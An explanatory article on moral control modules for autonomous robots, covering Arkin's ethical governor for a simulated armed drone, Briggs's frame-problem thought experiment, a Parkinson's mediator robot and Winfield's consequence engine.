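# Moral control modules for autonomous robots and how they adapt after failures

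## How robots choose actions and where moral rules enter

An ethical control module is a part of a robot's software that permits, blocks, alters or ranks the robot's proposed actions on moral grounds. Since the late 2000s, engineers have built such modules for machines including military robots, humanoids that remind patients about medicine, and unmanned aircraft. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), the first is generally credited to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 48 ethical machines in the research literature, some of them only designs on paper. Most of the rest are prototypes that ran in simulation or on small laboratory robots.

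The explanations that follow use the example of an elderly woman who lives in a flat with a care robot. The robot brings her a heart tablet, and she refuses it. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a close variant, in which the resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the medicine. They gave their robot three options: report to an off-site care worker at once, log the missed dose and wait for the next one, or remind her again. Reporting protects her health but limits her autonomy, meaning her freedom to run her own life, and logging does the reverse. If the robot only keeps reminding her, the effect is much the same as logging, so reminding is less of a compromise than it looks.

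### From sensors to motors

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings and goals into actions. Until about 1985, most researchers built controllers as a chain of three programs, a design called deliberative control. A sensing program turned camera or sonar readings into a model of the surroundings, a planner searched for steps that would lead to the goal, and an execution program carried them out. Such a controller can reach a goal many steps away, such as fetching a tablet from a cupboard in another room, but planning takes time, and the surroundings can change in the meantime. If one step goes wrong, the robot carries out the rest in circumstances they weren't planned for. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the researcher who chases the robot to press its stop button.

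Reactive control uses no plan. Short programs called behaviours each link a sensor reading directly to a response. Many behaviours run at once, and an arbitration rule determines which one drives the motors. The best-known example is Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986. These robots were quick and good at avoiding collisions, but much worse at errands. The most ambitious of them, Herbert, was built to collect soda cans, but Gat found no record that it ever completed this task without a fault.

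Many later robots combine the two in three layers. Stanford University's *Robot System Architectures* illustrates this with an office mail robot, and the medicine robot would work in much the same way. The medicine robot's planning layer orders the morning's deliveries and schedules recharging. A middle layer breaks "take the tablet to the bedroom" into driving to the door, opening it, announcing the delivery, holding out the tray and waiting. The reactive layer turns the wheels and stops them when a foot gets in the way, repeating its calculation at least several times a second. Gat distinguishes the layers by the information they store. The reactive layer stores almost nothing, the middle layer stores a record of the past, and the planning layer stores predictions.

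When nobody collects a parcel from Stanford's mail robot within a set time, the middle layer can move on to the next job and report to the planner that the delivery failed. If a woman refuses her heart tablet, a medicine robot with only a controller could respond the same way, because nothing in its software distinguishes a refused tablet from an uncollected parcel.

### Deontological and consequentialist rules

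A deontological rule forbids or requires a kind of action, whatever good would come of breaking the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar deontological theories hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. A robot with the rule "never override a competent adult's refusal" would log the missed dose and leave on both the first day and the third.

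A consequentialist rule ranks actions by how good or bad their expected outcomes are. The same encyclopedia's entry *Consequentialism* distinguishes theories that judge an act by its actual results from theories that judge it by foreseeable or likely ones. A robot can only forecast results, so the modules use expected ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer scores serious illness at −100 and the intrusion of a report to the care worker at −5, and that a report removes the medical risk. If one missed dose carries a 2 per cent chance of illness, logging has an expected score of −2, so the robot logs the dose rather than reporting it. If the chance rises to 10 per cent after three missed doses, logging scores −10 and the robot reports. If the designer had scored the intrusion at −12, the robot would still choose logging after three missed doses.

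Ramanayake and Nallur's module uses a more careful version of this calculation. It represents the resident's wellbeing as a probability distribution, which shifts towards low values the more important the medicine is and the more doses the resident has missed in a row. Each further reminder increases wellbeing by a fixed amount and reduces autonomy by more than the last.

Calling a robot deontological or consequentialist doesn't determine what it will do. "Report every missed dose" and "respect every refusal" are both deontological rules, but they lead to opposite actions. The label does determine which facts can change the robot's decision. A worse prognosis can change a consequentialist robot's decision, but not a deontological one's unless somebody has written an exception into the rule. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that these exceptions accumulate. Rules can also conflict. Ramanayake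 and Nallur's robot has one rule against disobeying the user and another that requires a report when a resident acknowledges the reminder but skips the medicine. If she also tells the robot not to tell the nurse, no action satisfies both rules. Consequentialist designs are difficult too, because somebody must trace the outcomes and assign numbers to them, and the −5 above had no particular basis.

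Evidence suggests that people tend to want such a robot to respect the refusal. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that residents, relatives and staff all put autonomy ahead of care when a resident declines a therapy session. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". This preference may not extend to refusing a heart tablet, and one participant put safety first in a case where staff might be unable to find a resident. Laakasuo and colleagues studied a situation closer to the medicine case. In four experiments with 2,150 participants in total, they described a human or robot nurse ordered by a doctor to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. Participants accepted forced medication less from the robot than from the human, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's wishes. Although these were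 reactions to written stories, they are a reason for caution about giving a robot the rules for human nurses unchanged.

### Four places for a moral rule

Arkin's notation for a controller, as laid out in Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, helps to show where a rule can go. A behaviour is a function β that turns a stimulus s into a response r. The stimulus has two parts, a class p (say, "resident refuses") and a certainty λ, and if λ is below a threshold τ the behaviour produces no response. The controller applies all its behaviours B to all the stimuli S, weights the responses by a set of gains G, and merges them with a coordination function C into one overall response ρ:

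ρ = C(G · B(S))

A designer can put moral rules inside each behaviour β, so that it never produces a forbidden response r. Alternatively, the designer can leave the behaviours alone and check the robot's overall response ρ just before it reaches the motors. Arkin's ethical governor works at this last stage, blocking or changing actions that violate stored constraints.

The two placements give different guarantees because behaviours that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. For example, one behaviour might keep the robot near the woman while it offers the tablet, and another might back it away from a table. Together they might leave the robot in the doorway, where it stops her from leaving the room, and only a check on the combined response, ρ, would detect this. Arkin presented the behaviour-level approach as initial thoughts that needed more research.

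A final check is also limited because it can only assess the actions that reach it. Most of the modules Dennis and Fisher examined veto or rank actions proposed by another part of the software. The best response to the woman's refusal may be to ask why she does not want the tablet, but a filter cannot produce that question if the controller never proposes it. In a similar example from Dennis and Fisher, a home robot might confirm that an owner who smokes knows the dangers, then leave the owner alone about it.

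A robot can also apply moral rules when it chooses between plans. In ETHAN, a system that Dennis and her co-workers tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft, the planner labels each candidate plan with the ethical principles it would breach, and a policy then ranks the plans by those breaches. For the medicine robot, "log and leave" might carry the label "fails to prevent harm" and "report" the label "overrides a refusal". Another design, the consequence engine, simulates each available action and scores the outcomes for the robot and for people. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes one version as a fourth layer on top of an ordinary three-layer controller. Comparing whole plans or simulated futures takes time, which the robot may not have when someone's foot is under its wheels.

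The last place moral rules can enter is training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy that earns more of them, so a designer can penalise pestering and reward timely reports. The robot may then behave well even though its policy contains no explicit rule about refusals that an engineer could find and edit. Nallur adds that the robot can learn only distinctions that its observations contain. If its microphones and cameras don't capture the difference between a considered refusal and a confused one, it cannot learn to treat them differently, whatever the rewards.

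### Written in or learned

An approach is top-down when people write the moral rules into the machine, and bottom-up when the machine derives them from examples or feedback. Top-down rules make behaviour predictable, but the people who write them have to foresee the situations the machine will face. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting one rule-governed self-driving car to local expectations would take nearly 200 ordered rules. Bottom-up systems adjust more easily to local habits, but nobody can guarantee that what they learn is ethical.

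Michael and Susan Anderson's medicine robot combines duties chosen by people with a principle learned from cases. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, lists three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm and to respect the patient's autonomy. A learning program then extracted a principle from cases in which humans had already judged the right decision. The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons put this principle into a Nao, a small commercial humanoid. An overseer, typically a doctor, enters the greatest harm that could follow from a missed dose and how long that harm would take to develop, with matching figures for the benefit. The robot uses these figures to work out when to remind the patient and when to email the overseer.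 All the learning took place before the robot went to work, so the principle would not have changed even if a patient's case had shown it to be wrong.

The kind of rule a robot follows is separate from how the robot got it. A program could learn a flat prohibition from examples, and a programmer could write a table of outcome scores by hand.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes machines that have moral effects from those that reason about ethics. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information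 about varied situations and applies general principles to decide what to do. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will, as normal adult humans do. In the flat, a timer that beeps at eleven would be an impact agent, and a dispenser that locks itself to prevent a double dose would be an implicit one. The Andersons' robot is an explicit agent, and the visiting nurse is a full one.

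Dennis and Fisher class the governor, the consequence engine, the Andersons' system and ETHAN as explicit ethical agents. This seems right by the test Tolmeijer and colleagues use, which is whether the moral premises appear directly in the program or its reasoning. None of them is a full ethical agent, and the case for calling them explicit is weaker for some than for others. Alan Winfield, who developed the consequence engine at Bristol Robotics Laboratory, classed his own robot as explicit in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), but he conceded that it could not justify its decisions afterwards and called it an "ethical zombie". It would not qualify as explicit on Dennis and Fisher's reading of Moor, which requires explicit agents to justify their choices. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) allowed that the line between implicit and explicit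 may sometimes be a matter of degree. Robots that get their morals entirely from training are the hardest to classify.

Some researchers think explicit reasoning is necessary. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which considers a care-home robot that fetches items such as medication and wallets, claims that no service robot is truly ethical unless it deliberates over the implications of its actions and disobeys some requests. A more modest argument for explicit reasoning is that engineers can inspect and correct a moral premise much more easily when it is stored in a definite place in the software.

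### What can change after a failure

Suppose the robot logged the refusal and left, and the woman became seriously ill. Its choice depended on its picture of the world (W), its moral rules (M) and the actions open to it (A). Roughly, the robot took the action in A that best fit M, given W. A designer who wants a different result next time can change any of the three.

The robot may have had false information about the world. Perhaps the woman was answering the television, or the robot's records listed the heart tablet as a vitamin. In that case the rules worked as intended, and the fix is better speech recognition or a corrected record. Gat advised letting stored information in the reactive layer expire after a short, fixed time so that errors in it cannot last. A note such as "this resident always refuses on Mondays" does not expire unless somebody sets a date, so an error in it can persist.

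If the robot had all its facts right and still waited too long, the fault lies in the moral rules, and the designer might lower the level of risk at which it reports. The same change would do harm if the actual fault was that the robot misheard the woman. It would still mishear people, and it would also start overriding residents who meant what they said.

Operators can narrow a robot's range of actions before they find the cause of a failure. The care home, for example, can take the robot off medicine rounds and let it go on carrying water in the meantime. A moral rule forbids an action only in the circumstances the rule describes, whereas narrowing the range removes the action in all circumstances. Arkin's ethical adaptor, part of his design for military robots, narrows the range using a number that rises with unexpected harm. When the number passes a set limit, the adaptor stops permitting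 any lethal action. Doing less is usually the cautious choice for a weapon, but if the care robot stops bringing the woman in the flat her tablet, somebody else has to bring it.

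## The ethical governor: blocking forbidden actions before they happen

Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built the first ethical governor in 2009 for a simulated armed aircraft. It checks a proposed attack against a set of conditions, and if any check fails, the aircraft does not shoot and carries on with its mission. This design relies on the fact that not firing is nearly always an option. The Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, a web page about the wider project at Arkin's laboratory, gives the aim as "an artificial conscience", though the governor is simpler than that.

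The ethical governor is named after the mechanical governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within set limits. Arkin's version receives the controller's overall response, ρ, before it reaches the motors. If ρ involves lethal force and breaks a rule, the governor replaces it with the null response ø, which in the prototype meant flying on. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a 2012 overview by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, also lets the governor substitute another acceptable response. In either case, the governor reports the broken rule to the planner and the operator so they can look for another course of action.

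### From sensor readings to a permission

The governor first turns the situation into a list of true-or-false assertions, then tests them against stored rules. A program called the evidence generator produces the assertions from sensor data, details of any target, the controller's proposed response, the geography of the mission and any outside intelligence. Examples are "target is within the kill zone" (the area where orders allow attacks) and "target is near a medical facility". The generator posts the assertions on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. It recomputes them each time the controller proposes a response, so it doesn't keep outdated assertions.

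Next, the constraint marshaller fetches the active rules from two databases. The long-term database holds the laws of war, and the short-term one holds the rules of engagement, which are the orders for a particular mission. The group calls each rule a constraint and stores it as a record with seven fields. The example here is the rule that protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
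|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Switches the rule on or off for this mission | Active |
| Brief description | Gives people a short label | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Gives people the law or order behind the rule | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
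| Classification | Sorts rules into classes, so that the program can take them in order | (none shown) |
| Logical form | States the condition that the program tests | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

The governor uses the origin and the descriptions only to send an operator a readable reason when it blocks an attack.

The constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, then applies the rules. It runs only while the robot is authorised to use lethal force, the mission has a military need for that force, and a person has accepted responsibility. The robot must also have identified the target with a certainty above the threshold τ. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the robot could manoeuvre to get a better look if the certainty is too low.

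The interpreter checks the prohibitions first. The robot respects a prohibition when its logical form is false, and every active prohibition must be false. A single true result blocks the action, however valuable the target. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner. Otherwise, it reports the problem and replans.

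If no prohibition stands in the way, the interpreter turns to the obligations, and at least one of these has to be true. Only then does the damage estimator look for the way of attacking that does least harm. Writing F for the logical form of each prohibition, O for that of each obligation, and D for "the estimator found an acceptable way", the whole test is:

attack only if (¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ D

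The last component, the lethality permitter, sits between the controller and the aircraft's actuators. If any part of the test fails, the permitter receives a suppression message and removes the lethal action from the response.

### Why permission is not enough

The middle bracket of the formula is unusual. Most rulebooks neither forbid nor require many everyday actions, but the governor treats a merely permitted attack as if it were forbidden.

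Arkin's robot may fire only when a rule obliges it to, so it holds fire if the aircraft meets a situation that none of the rule-writers foresaw and no prohibition or obligation covers. A robot that may do anything not forbidden would be free to fire in that situation.

The protection this gives depends on how narrowly people write the obligations. One obligation in the group's simulations, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", covers every enemy convoy the aircraft could meet. When an obligation that broad applies, only the prohibitions and the damage estimate can restrain the aircraft, so a missing prohibition becomes dangerous again. The word "obligation" is also slightly misleading, because an obligation never overrides a prohibition and the governor never starts an attack that the controller has not proposed. In practice, an obligation is an additional condition that a proposed attack must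 meet before the governor allows it.

The same rule would work badly for the medicine robot. The robot is allowed to remind the woman about her tablet a second time but is perhaps not obliged to, so a governor of this kind would keep it silent. Requiring an obligation works for actions where doing nothing is the safe default, which is true of only a few of a care robot's actions, such as physically restraining someone.

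### Looking for the least harmful way

The damage estimator makes a consequentialist calculation within the deontological limits. Arkin's group based it on Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, a stricter version of the doctrine of double effect. Under Walzer's principle, an attacker must not intend civilian deaths and must also aim to reduce them as far as possible.

The estimator begins with the most effective means available and tries every position from which the attack would succeed. It tests the prohibitions again for each position, since an otherwise lawful attack may damage a hospital from some angles. Of the positions that pass, it keeps the one with the lowest total of expected casualties and damage to buildings. It then checks whether that total is acceptable given the target's military necessity, which a person rates from 1 to 5. If the total is too high, or if no position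 passed, the estimator moves to a less effective means and searches again. When it runs out of means, the governor blocks the attack.

The prototype used this table to decide what was acceptable:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's group made up the values for the demonstration, and the table does not define "low" as a number of deaths. Its structure still matters because any real table would probably have a similar one. The bottom row permits even high damage, so a person who rates a target at 5 removes the damage limit and leaves only the prohibitions.

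The search also does less than Walzer asks. The group's algorithm minimises harm within each means, but it stops at the first means that has a position under the acceptable limit. It never tests the remaining means, even though a milder one might achieve the same end with fewer deaths. An engineer could fix this by letting the search run to the end, which would take somewhat longer.

### A cemetery and a convoy

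The group tested the governor in MissionLab, the laboratory's own robot simulator. They gave a simulated aircraft a flight path over two kill zones and set its controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. The targets were small groups of low importance, with a military necessity of 2.

In the first scenario, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator produces assertions, including that the aircraft has identified the target, that the target is in the kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The landmark assertion triggers the cultural property prohibition. The permitter suppresses the attack, and the governor makes the reason available to the human commander.

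Most people would probably say that one should not attack mourners at a graveside. The governor also ruled out the attack, but it did so because the cemetery was classed as protected property, not because of the funeral. This rule would not have protected the same mourners on open ground a mile away.

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the decision passes to the damage estimator. Some attack positions would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid outright, and others would damage the apartment building, causing more harm than the target's importance justifies. The estimator eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack,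 although the people in the taxi may die.

The hospital and the taxi illustrate the two kinds of rule. Damaging the hospital was forbidden, however highly the convoy's importance was rated. Only the damage table limited harm to the taxi's occupants, and at this rating it allows a low level of harm. The designers decided before the aircraft took off whether one possible death counts as "low".

Both runs confirm that the program follows its rules, but they demonstrate only two chosen cases, and the group did not measure how often the governor would make mistakes across many cases. Arkin similarly told Weng (2017), in the interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the work was a proof-of-concept prototype that nobody intended to field.

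### What the prototype left out

Arkin's group designed the governor around deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The prototype instead used propositional logic, which has only true-or-false statements combined with AND, OR and NOT. "Prohibition" is therefore only a label in the program's type field. The program enforces prohibitions through the order of its if-statements, which test prohibitions first and allow nothing to override them.

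The choice between ordinary and deontic logic hardly matters for a yes-or-no decision about one action, but it would matter if the robot had to reason about its duties, for example to work out what it owes someone after breaking a rule. Arkin and colleagues thought ordinary logic was enough for war because the laws and orders are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. They expected deontic logic to suit healthcare better. By 2017 Arkin was less committed, and told Weng that deontic logic "may or may not matter". He valued logical systems because they can explain their reasoning to a person afterwards, which neural networks generally could not.

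A larger omission is ethical behavioural control, Arkin's name for putting the moral rules inside each behaviour. Arkin and Briggs compare it, in the language of steam engines, to not shovelling too much coal. In their notation the requirement is:

for every stimulus sⱼ, the response rᵢⱼ = βᵢ(sⱼ) must lie outside R_l-unethical

Here βᵢ is one behaviour and R_l-unethical is the set of unethical lethal responses. The formula states what each behaviour must achieve but not how. To determine whether a response is unethical, a behaviour would need much of the governor's evidence and many of its constraints, and it would have to consult them in the robot's fastest layer. Arkin did not formalise the approach.

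The group expected that any robot in real use would have both a controller with built-in restraint and the governor as a second line of defence. They built the governor and demonstrated it behind a controller with no restraint. This was a hard test of the governor's logic, but any mistake by the governor would have gone straight through to the weapon.

### Where the facts come from

Every step so far starts from assertions such as "target identified" and "target near a medical facility". If one of them is false, the interpreter will apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts, and its report to the operator will still look sound. Arkin's group called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption" of the research. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues conceded that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed machines would eventually surpass people at it. Dennis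 and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied the relevant facts as part of the scenario. The simulations therefore did not test the assumption.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs argues that better cameras would not be enough to make the assumption safe. His example is a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans. The robot's only moral rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to someone who is away. A perfect moral reasoner for this room would take a line or two of code, so any wrongdoing has to come from the robot's failure to grasp the facts.

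A robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower of cans. The operator then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it knocks the tower down because it has no rule connecting "go straight" with "tower falls". A programmer can add that rule, but then the red tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. Each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting cans, multiplies the cases. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of an action's many consequences matter without checking them all. With too few rules the robot misses the harm, and with too many it can spend so long checking for possible tricks that it never acts.

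Arkin's governor avoids part of this problem because it assesses the robot's actual response rather than the words of a command. However, it can account only for consequences that someone has programmed into it. It can connect an attack with damage to a hospital because the group programmed blast areas and mapped the hospital. It has no assertion covering less direct harm, such as a hospital losing electricity because an attack cut the supply line.

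The operator in Briggs's story next tries lying. He tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green, and the robot accepts the claim. The designers then make it rely on its sensors over what people say. So the operator says that the owner has just given him the red tower, which no sensor can check, and the robot knocks it over. The designers respond by making the robot disbelieve everything an operator says after an unethical order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to honest people. A user who had merely forgotten which tower was which could not convince the robot that the order was a mistake.

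Briggs concludes that the robot has to tell a deliberate wrong from a mistaken one, which means working out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will bring down the red tower, and still wants it done. A short exchange might settle this. The robot could point out that going straight will destroy the tower, and an honest operator would apologise. But a dishonest one could lie again, and Briggs does not claim to have a full solution.

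The thought experiment applies quite directly to the governor, which uses mission geography and outside intelligence as well as its own sensor data. If someone left the hospital off the map, the governor would approve the attack even though its rules hadn't changed. An enemy could also use the prohibitions for protection by parking next to a shrine.

Arkin's best answer is to limit the robot to narrow tasks. He told Weng that he never tried to capture all the laws of war, only those that matter in tasks such as clearing a building, where the robot's behaviour is easier to predict. A narrower task reduces the frame problem because fewer consequences can arise. It helps much less against deception, because a liar needs only one false fact that the rules depend on. Human soldiers also act on bad maps and false reports. Briggs's argument shows that a governor cannot guarantee ethical behaviour,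 but it doesn't settle whether a robot with one might still do better than a person.

### Better than soldiers?

In *Counterpoint*, part of a magazine debate about autonomous weapons, Arkin (2015) argues that a robot could eventually beat the "unfortunate low bar" set by human behavior in war, though he does not expect one ever to be perfectly ethical. He writes that soldiers have killed civilians for millennia and that modern combat puts them under pressures no human is built to withstand.

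One of his reasons is that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It also has no anger or frustration to cloud its judgement. He thinks it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", a human tendency to fit new evidence to what one already expects. He cites this tendency as one factor in the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots might have better sensors, use information from many sources faster, and be able to watch a mixed team of soldiers and machines and report violations by either.

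Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Making a robot indifferent to its own survival requires no breakthrough, and it is useful because a robot that can risk destruction can move closer and may learn whether someone is armed. The advantages in sensing and information depend on the assumption that Briggs attacks. The point about scenario fulfilment seems the weakest, because a program trained or written for certain patterns can still misclassify an unfamiliar case as a familiar one, even though it has no expectations in the human sense.

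Nobody knows yet whether such machines would behave better than people in the same situation. The governor's demonstrations don't answer this, because no human faced the cemetery or convoy scenario for comparison. One can also agree with Arkin that any armed robot should have ethical programming without accepting that as a reason to build one. If the benefit comes from checking each attack against the law, a similar check on weapons that people fire might provide much of it. Arkin welcomes the idea of ethical advisory systems for human soldiers.

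His practical proposals are more cautious than his main claim. He would confine autonomous weapons to specialised missions where "bounded morality" applies, so the robot only has to meet the moral standards of the situations its designers had in mind. He would always use them alongside soldiers, and in wars between states rather than against insurgents, because they would meet fewer civilians there. He supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until researchers had shown that the humanitarian benefit was achievable, but he opposed a permanent ban as premature.

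In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) reviews two rounds of this debate between Arkin and his critics. He finds the case for letting robots choose targets in restricted settings stronger than the critics admit. He still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it, and looks for the reason in the just war principles that govern conduct during fighting. Such an objection would stand even if the governor worked flawlessly and robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so Arkin's argument that robots would save civilian lives does not answer it.

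### A governor for patients and their caregivers

The governor's next use was in healthcare. Parkinson's disease gradually takes away control of the muscles, including those of the face. The resulting blank expression, which clinicians call facial masking, can make patients seem bored or hostile when they are neither. Caregivers misread them, which harms the relationship and may harm the care. In the 2015 conference paper *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin proposed a robot that sits in on sessions between patients and caregivers and steps in when someone's dignity is threatened.

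The evidence generator and the blackboard carry over almost unchanged from the military design. The governor now monitors two people instead of the robot's own proposed actions, because the robot does nothing most of the time. A broken rule makes the robot act. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules. The military governor only had to set one variable, permission to fire, to true or false, whereas a mediator must choose among several things to say and do. Each rule has the same fields as a military constraint, except that it drops the classification and adds an output that selects a type of response.

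| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays well above its own average for longer than a set time | Turns to the patient and suggests calming down |
| No foul language | The number of offensive remarks passes a limit | The same |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, beyond an "uh-huh" or "I see" | The same |
| No withdrawal | The patient stays silent for longer than a set time | Asks whether the patient feels bad, invites an answer or tells a joke |
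| Stay in the session | The seat sensor registers nobody for longer than a set time | Asks the patient to come back |
| Keep everyone safe | The situation matches a stored risk to the patient or the caregiver | Says that it is unsafe and asks them to stop |

To apply the yelling rule, the robot measures the patient's average volume, α, in decibels during the first few minutes. Afterwards it treats the patient as yelling if the volume stays above α + τ for long enough. Shim and Arkin still had to find the margin τ and the minimum duration by experiment. The safety rule uses a list of risks that staff draw from the patient's medical history and doctor's instructions.

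When several rules fire at once, the robot follows a priority order set by an expert and picks at random between rules of equal rank. It speaks only one line at a time, taken from the highest-ranking response, but it can add gestures from the others if the gestures do not need the same joints. It also keeps a short history of its interventions, so if it has told the patient to calm down and the yelling continues, it drops that response and tries another.

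Briggs's problem also arises here in a milder form. Parkinson's often weakens the voice as well as facial expression, so a patient who is taking a full part in the conversation could speak too quietly to reach the volume threshold. The robot would then remark that they are not talking much, repeating the misreading it was meant to prevent.

It is also odd that five of the six rules apply to the patient's behaviour, since the trouble starts when a caregiver misjudges a patient. The conditions that trigger the rules mention the caregiver only as someone the patient talks over or someone who may be at risk. A caregiver who talked down to a patient for an hour would not trigger any of the 2015 rules. The sources may partly explain this. Shim and Arkin took the rules about anger largely from a manual on outpatient treatment for substance abuse, along with general advice on angry people, and added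 work on rapport in therapy. A manual that teaches staff to manage difficult clients naturally focuses on the clients' behaviour.

An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's reviewed the rules and noticed a similar problem. The expert wrote that the interventions must not blame patients and that instructions from such manuals can be too harsh for people with this disease. The expert also wanted safety to outrank every other rule and the patient's diagnosis to carry more weight. Shim and Arkin revised the design accordingly.

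They then put the governor on a humanoid robot, staged several situations and filmed its interventions. According to Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the team showed the videos to people aged 60 or over and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. (Arkin gave Weng a lower limit of 50 for the tests then under way.) Torres (2017), in *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot*, reports that the nine participants had mixed reactions. They liked the robot's concern for safety but disliked its commanding and critical tone, worried about privacy, and wanted to know whether both people would have to consent to its presence. In one scenario, a patient grows loud because a pill bottle will not open, and the robot says that it understands and suggests calming down a little. One participant said "I'd smack him" about being told to "please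 calm down" by a robot.

The interviews cannot establish whether the robot improves anyone's care, because the nine participants watched recordings and none of them was the patient in the scene. Arkin told Weng in early 2017 that work with actual Parkinson's patients was still to come. The interviews were still a useful check on the rules. The robot detected the raised voice correctly and applied the right rule, but people found the result insulting. The expert had warned about blame two years earlier, so the problem seems to go beyond the wording of a line or two. A rule that treats the patient's anger as the violation will sound like a reproach however politely the robot phrases it.

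Later work from the same laboratory turned to the relationship between patient and caregiver. Pettinati and Arkin drew on transformative mediation, a practice that concentrates on how the two sides treat each other, to decide which patterns a robot should look for. They cite experiments suggesting that a robot can help. In one, a robot that answered an insult during a group task repaired the victim's feelings towards the person who made it. In another, a robotic lamp used only nonverbal cues to limit hostility between arguing married couples.

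Another way to get better rules is to ask people what they think is right before writing any. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) describes surveys of ordinary adults and ethics experts about two situations: a robot sorting pills with an older adult and a robot playing a game with a child. The ordinary adults gave their own moral choices, while the experts applied formal ethical theories. The answers are meant to inform an architecture that follows the way people make ethical decisions. Before writing a rule, designers could then learn of complaints like that of the person who would have smacked the robot.

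## The consequence engine: simulating outcomes before acting

The ethical governor can account only for consequences that someone has programmed into it. A consequence engine can predict some that nobody programmed, because it simulates each available action before scoring the outcomes. In Briggs's room of soda cans, a robot that could simulate its own motion and the tower in front of it would predict that "go straight" brings the tower down, even if no programmer had connected the two. It still would have no information about whose tower it was unless somebody had put that in the model.

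Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, built such an engine for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot designed for teaching engineering. The engine simulates each possible action in turn, starting from the current positions of the robot, the people and the hazards. After each simulation, an evaluator uses the predicted result to give the robot and each person a danger score. Once every action has been scored, a short if-then rule determines which ones the controller may choose from. The engine runs alongside the controller, so the robot can still drive with the engine off.

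### A hole in the ground

Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with the example of a robot and a person both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole, which they treat as fatal.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
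| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

The rule has two halves:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, output the actions that are safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, output the action or actions that are least dangerous for the person.

Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the second half applies and the robot goes ahead right. It drives into her on purpose, because a bump at low speed stops her before she reaches the edge. If she were standing well away from the hole, her scores would all be 0, so the first half would apply and the robot would turn left or stand still. The first half would also apply if she would fall whatever the robot did, because her scores would all be 10, and the robot would then protect itself.

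The rule resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting one come to harm through inaction. Winfield and colleagues note the similarity but don't suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

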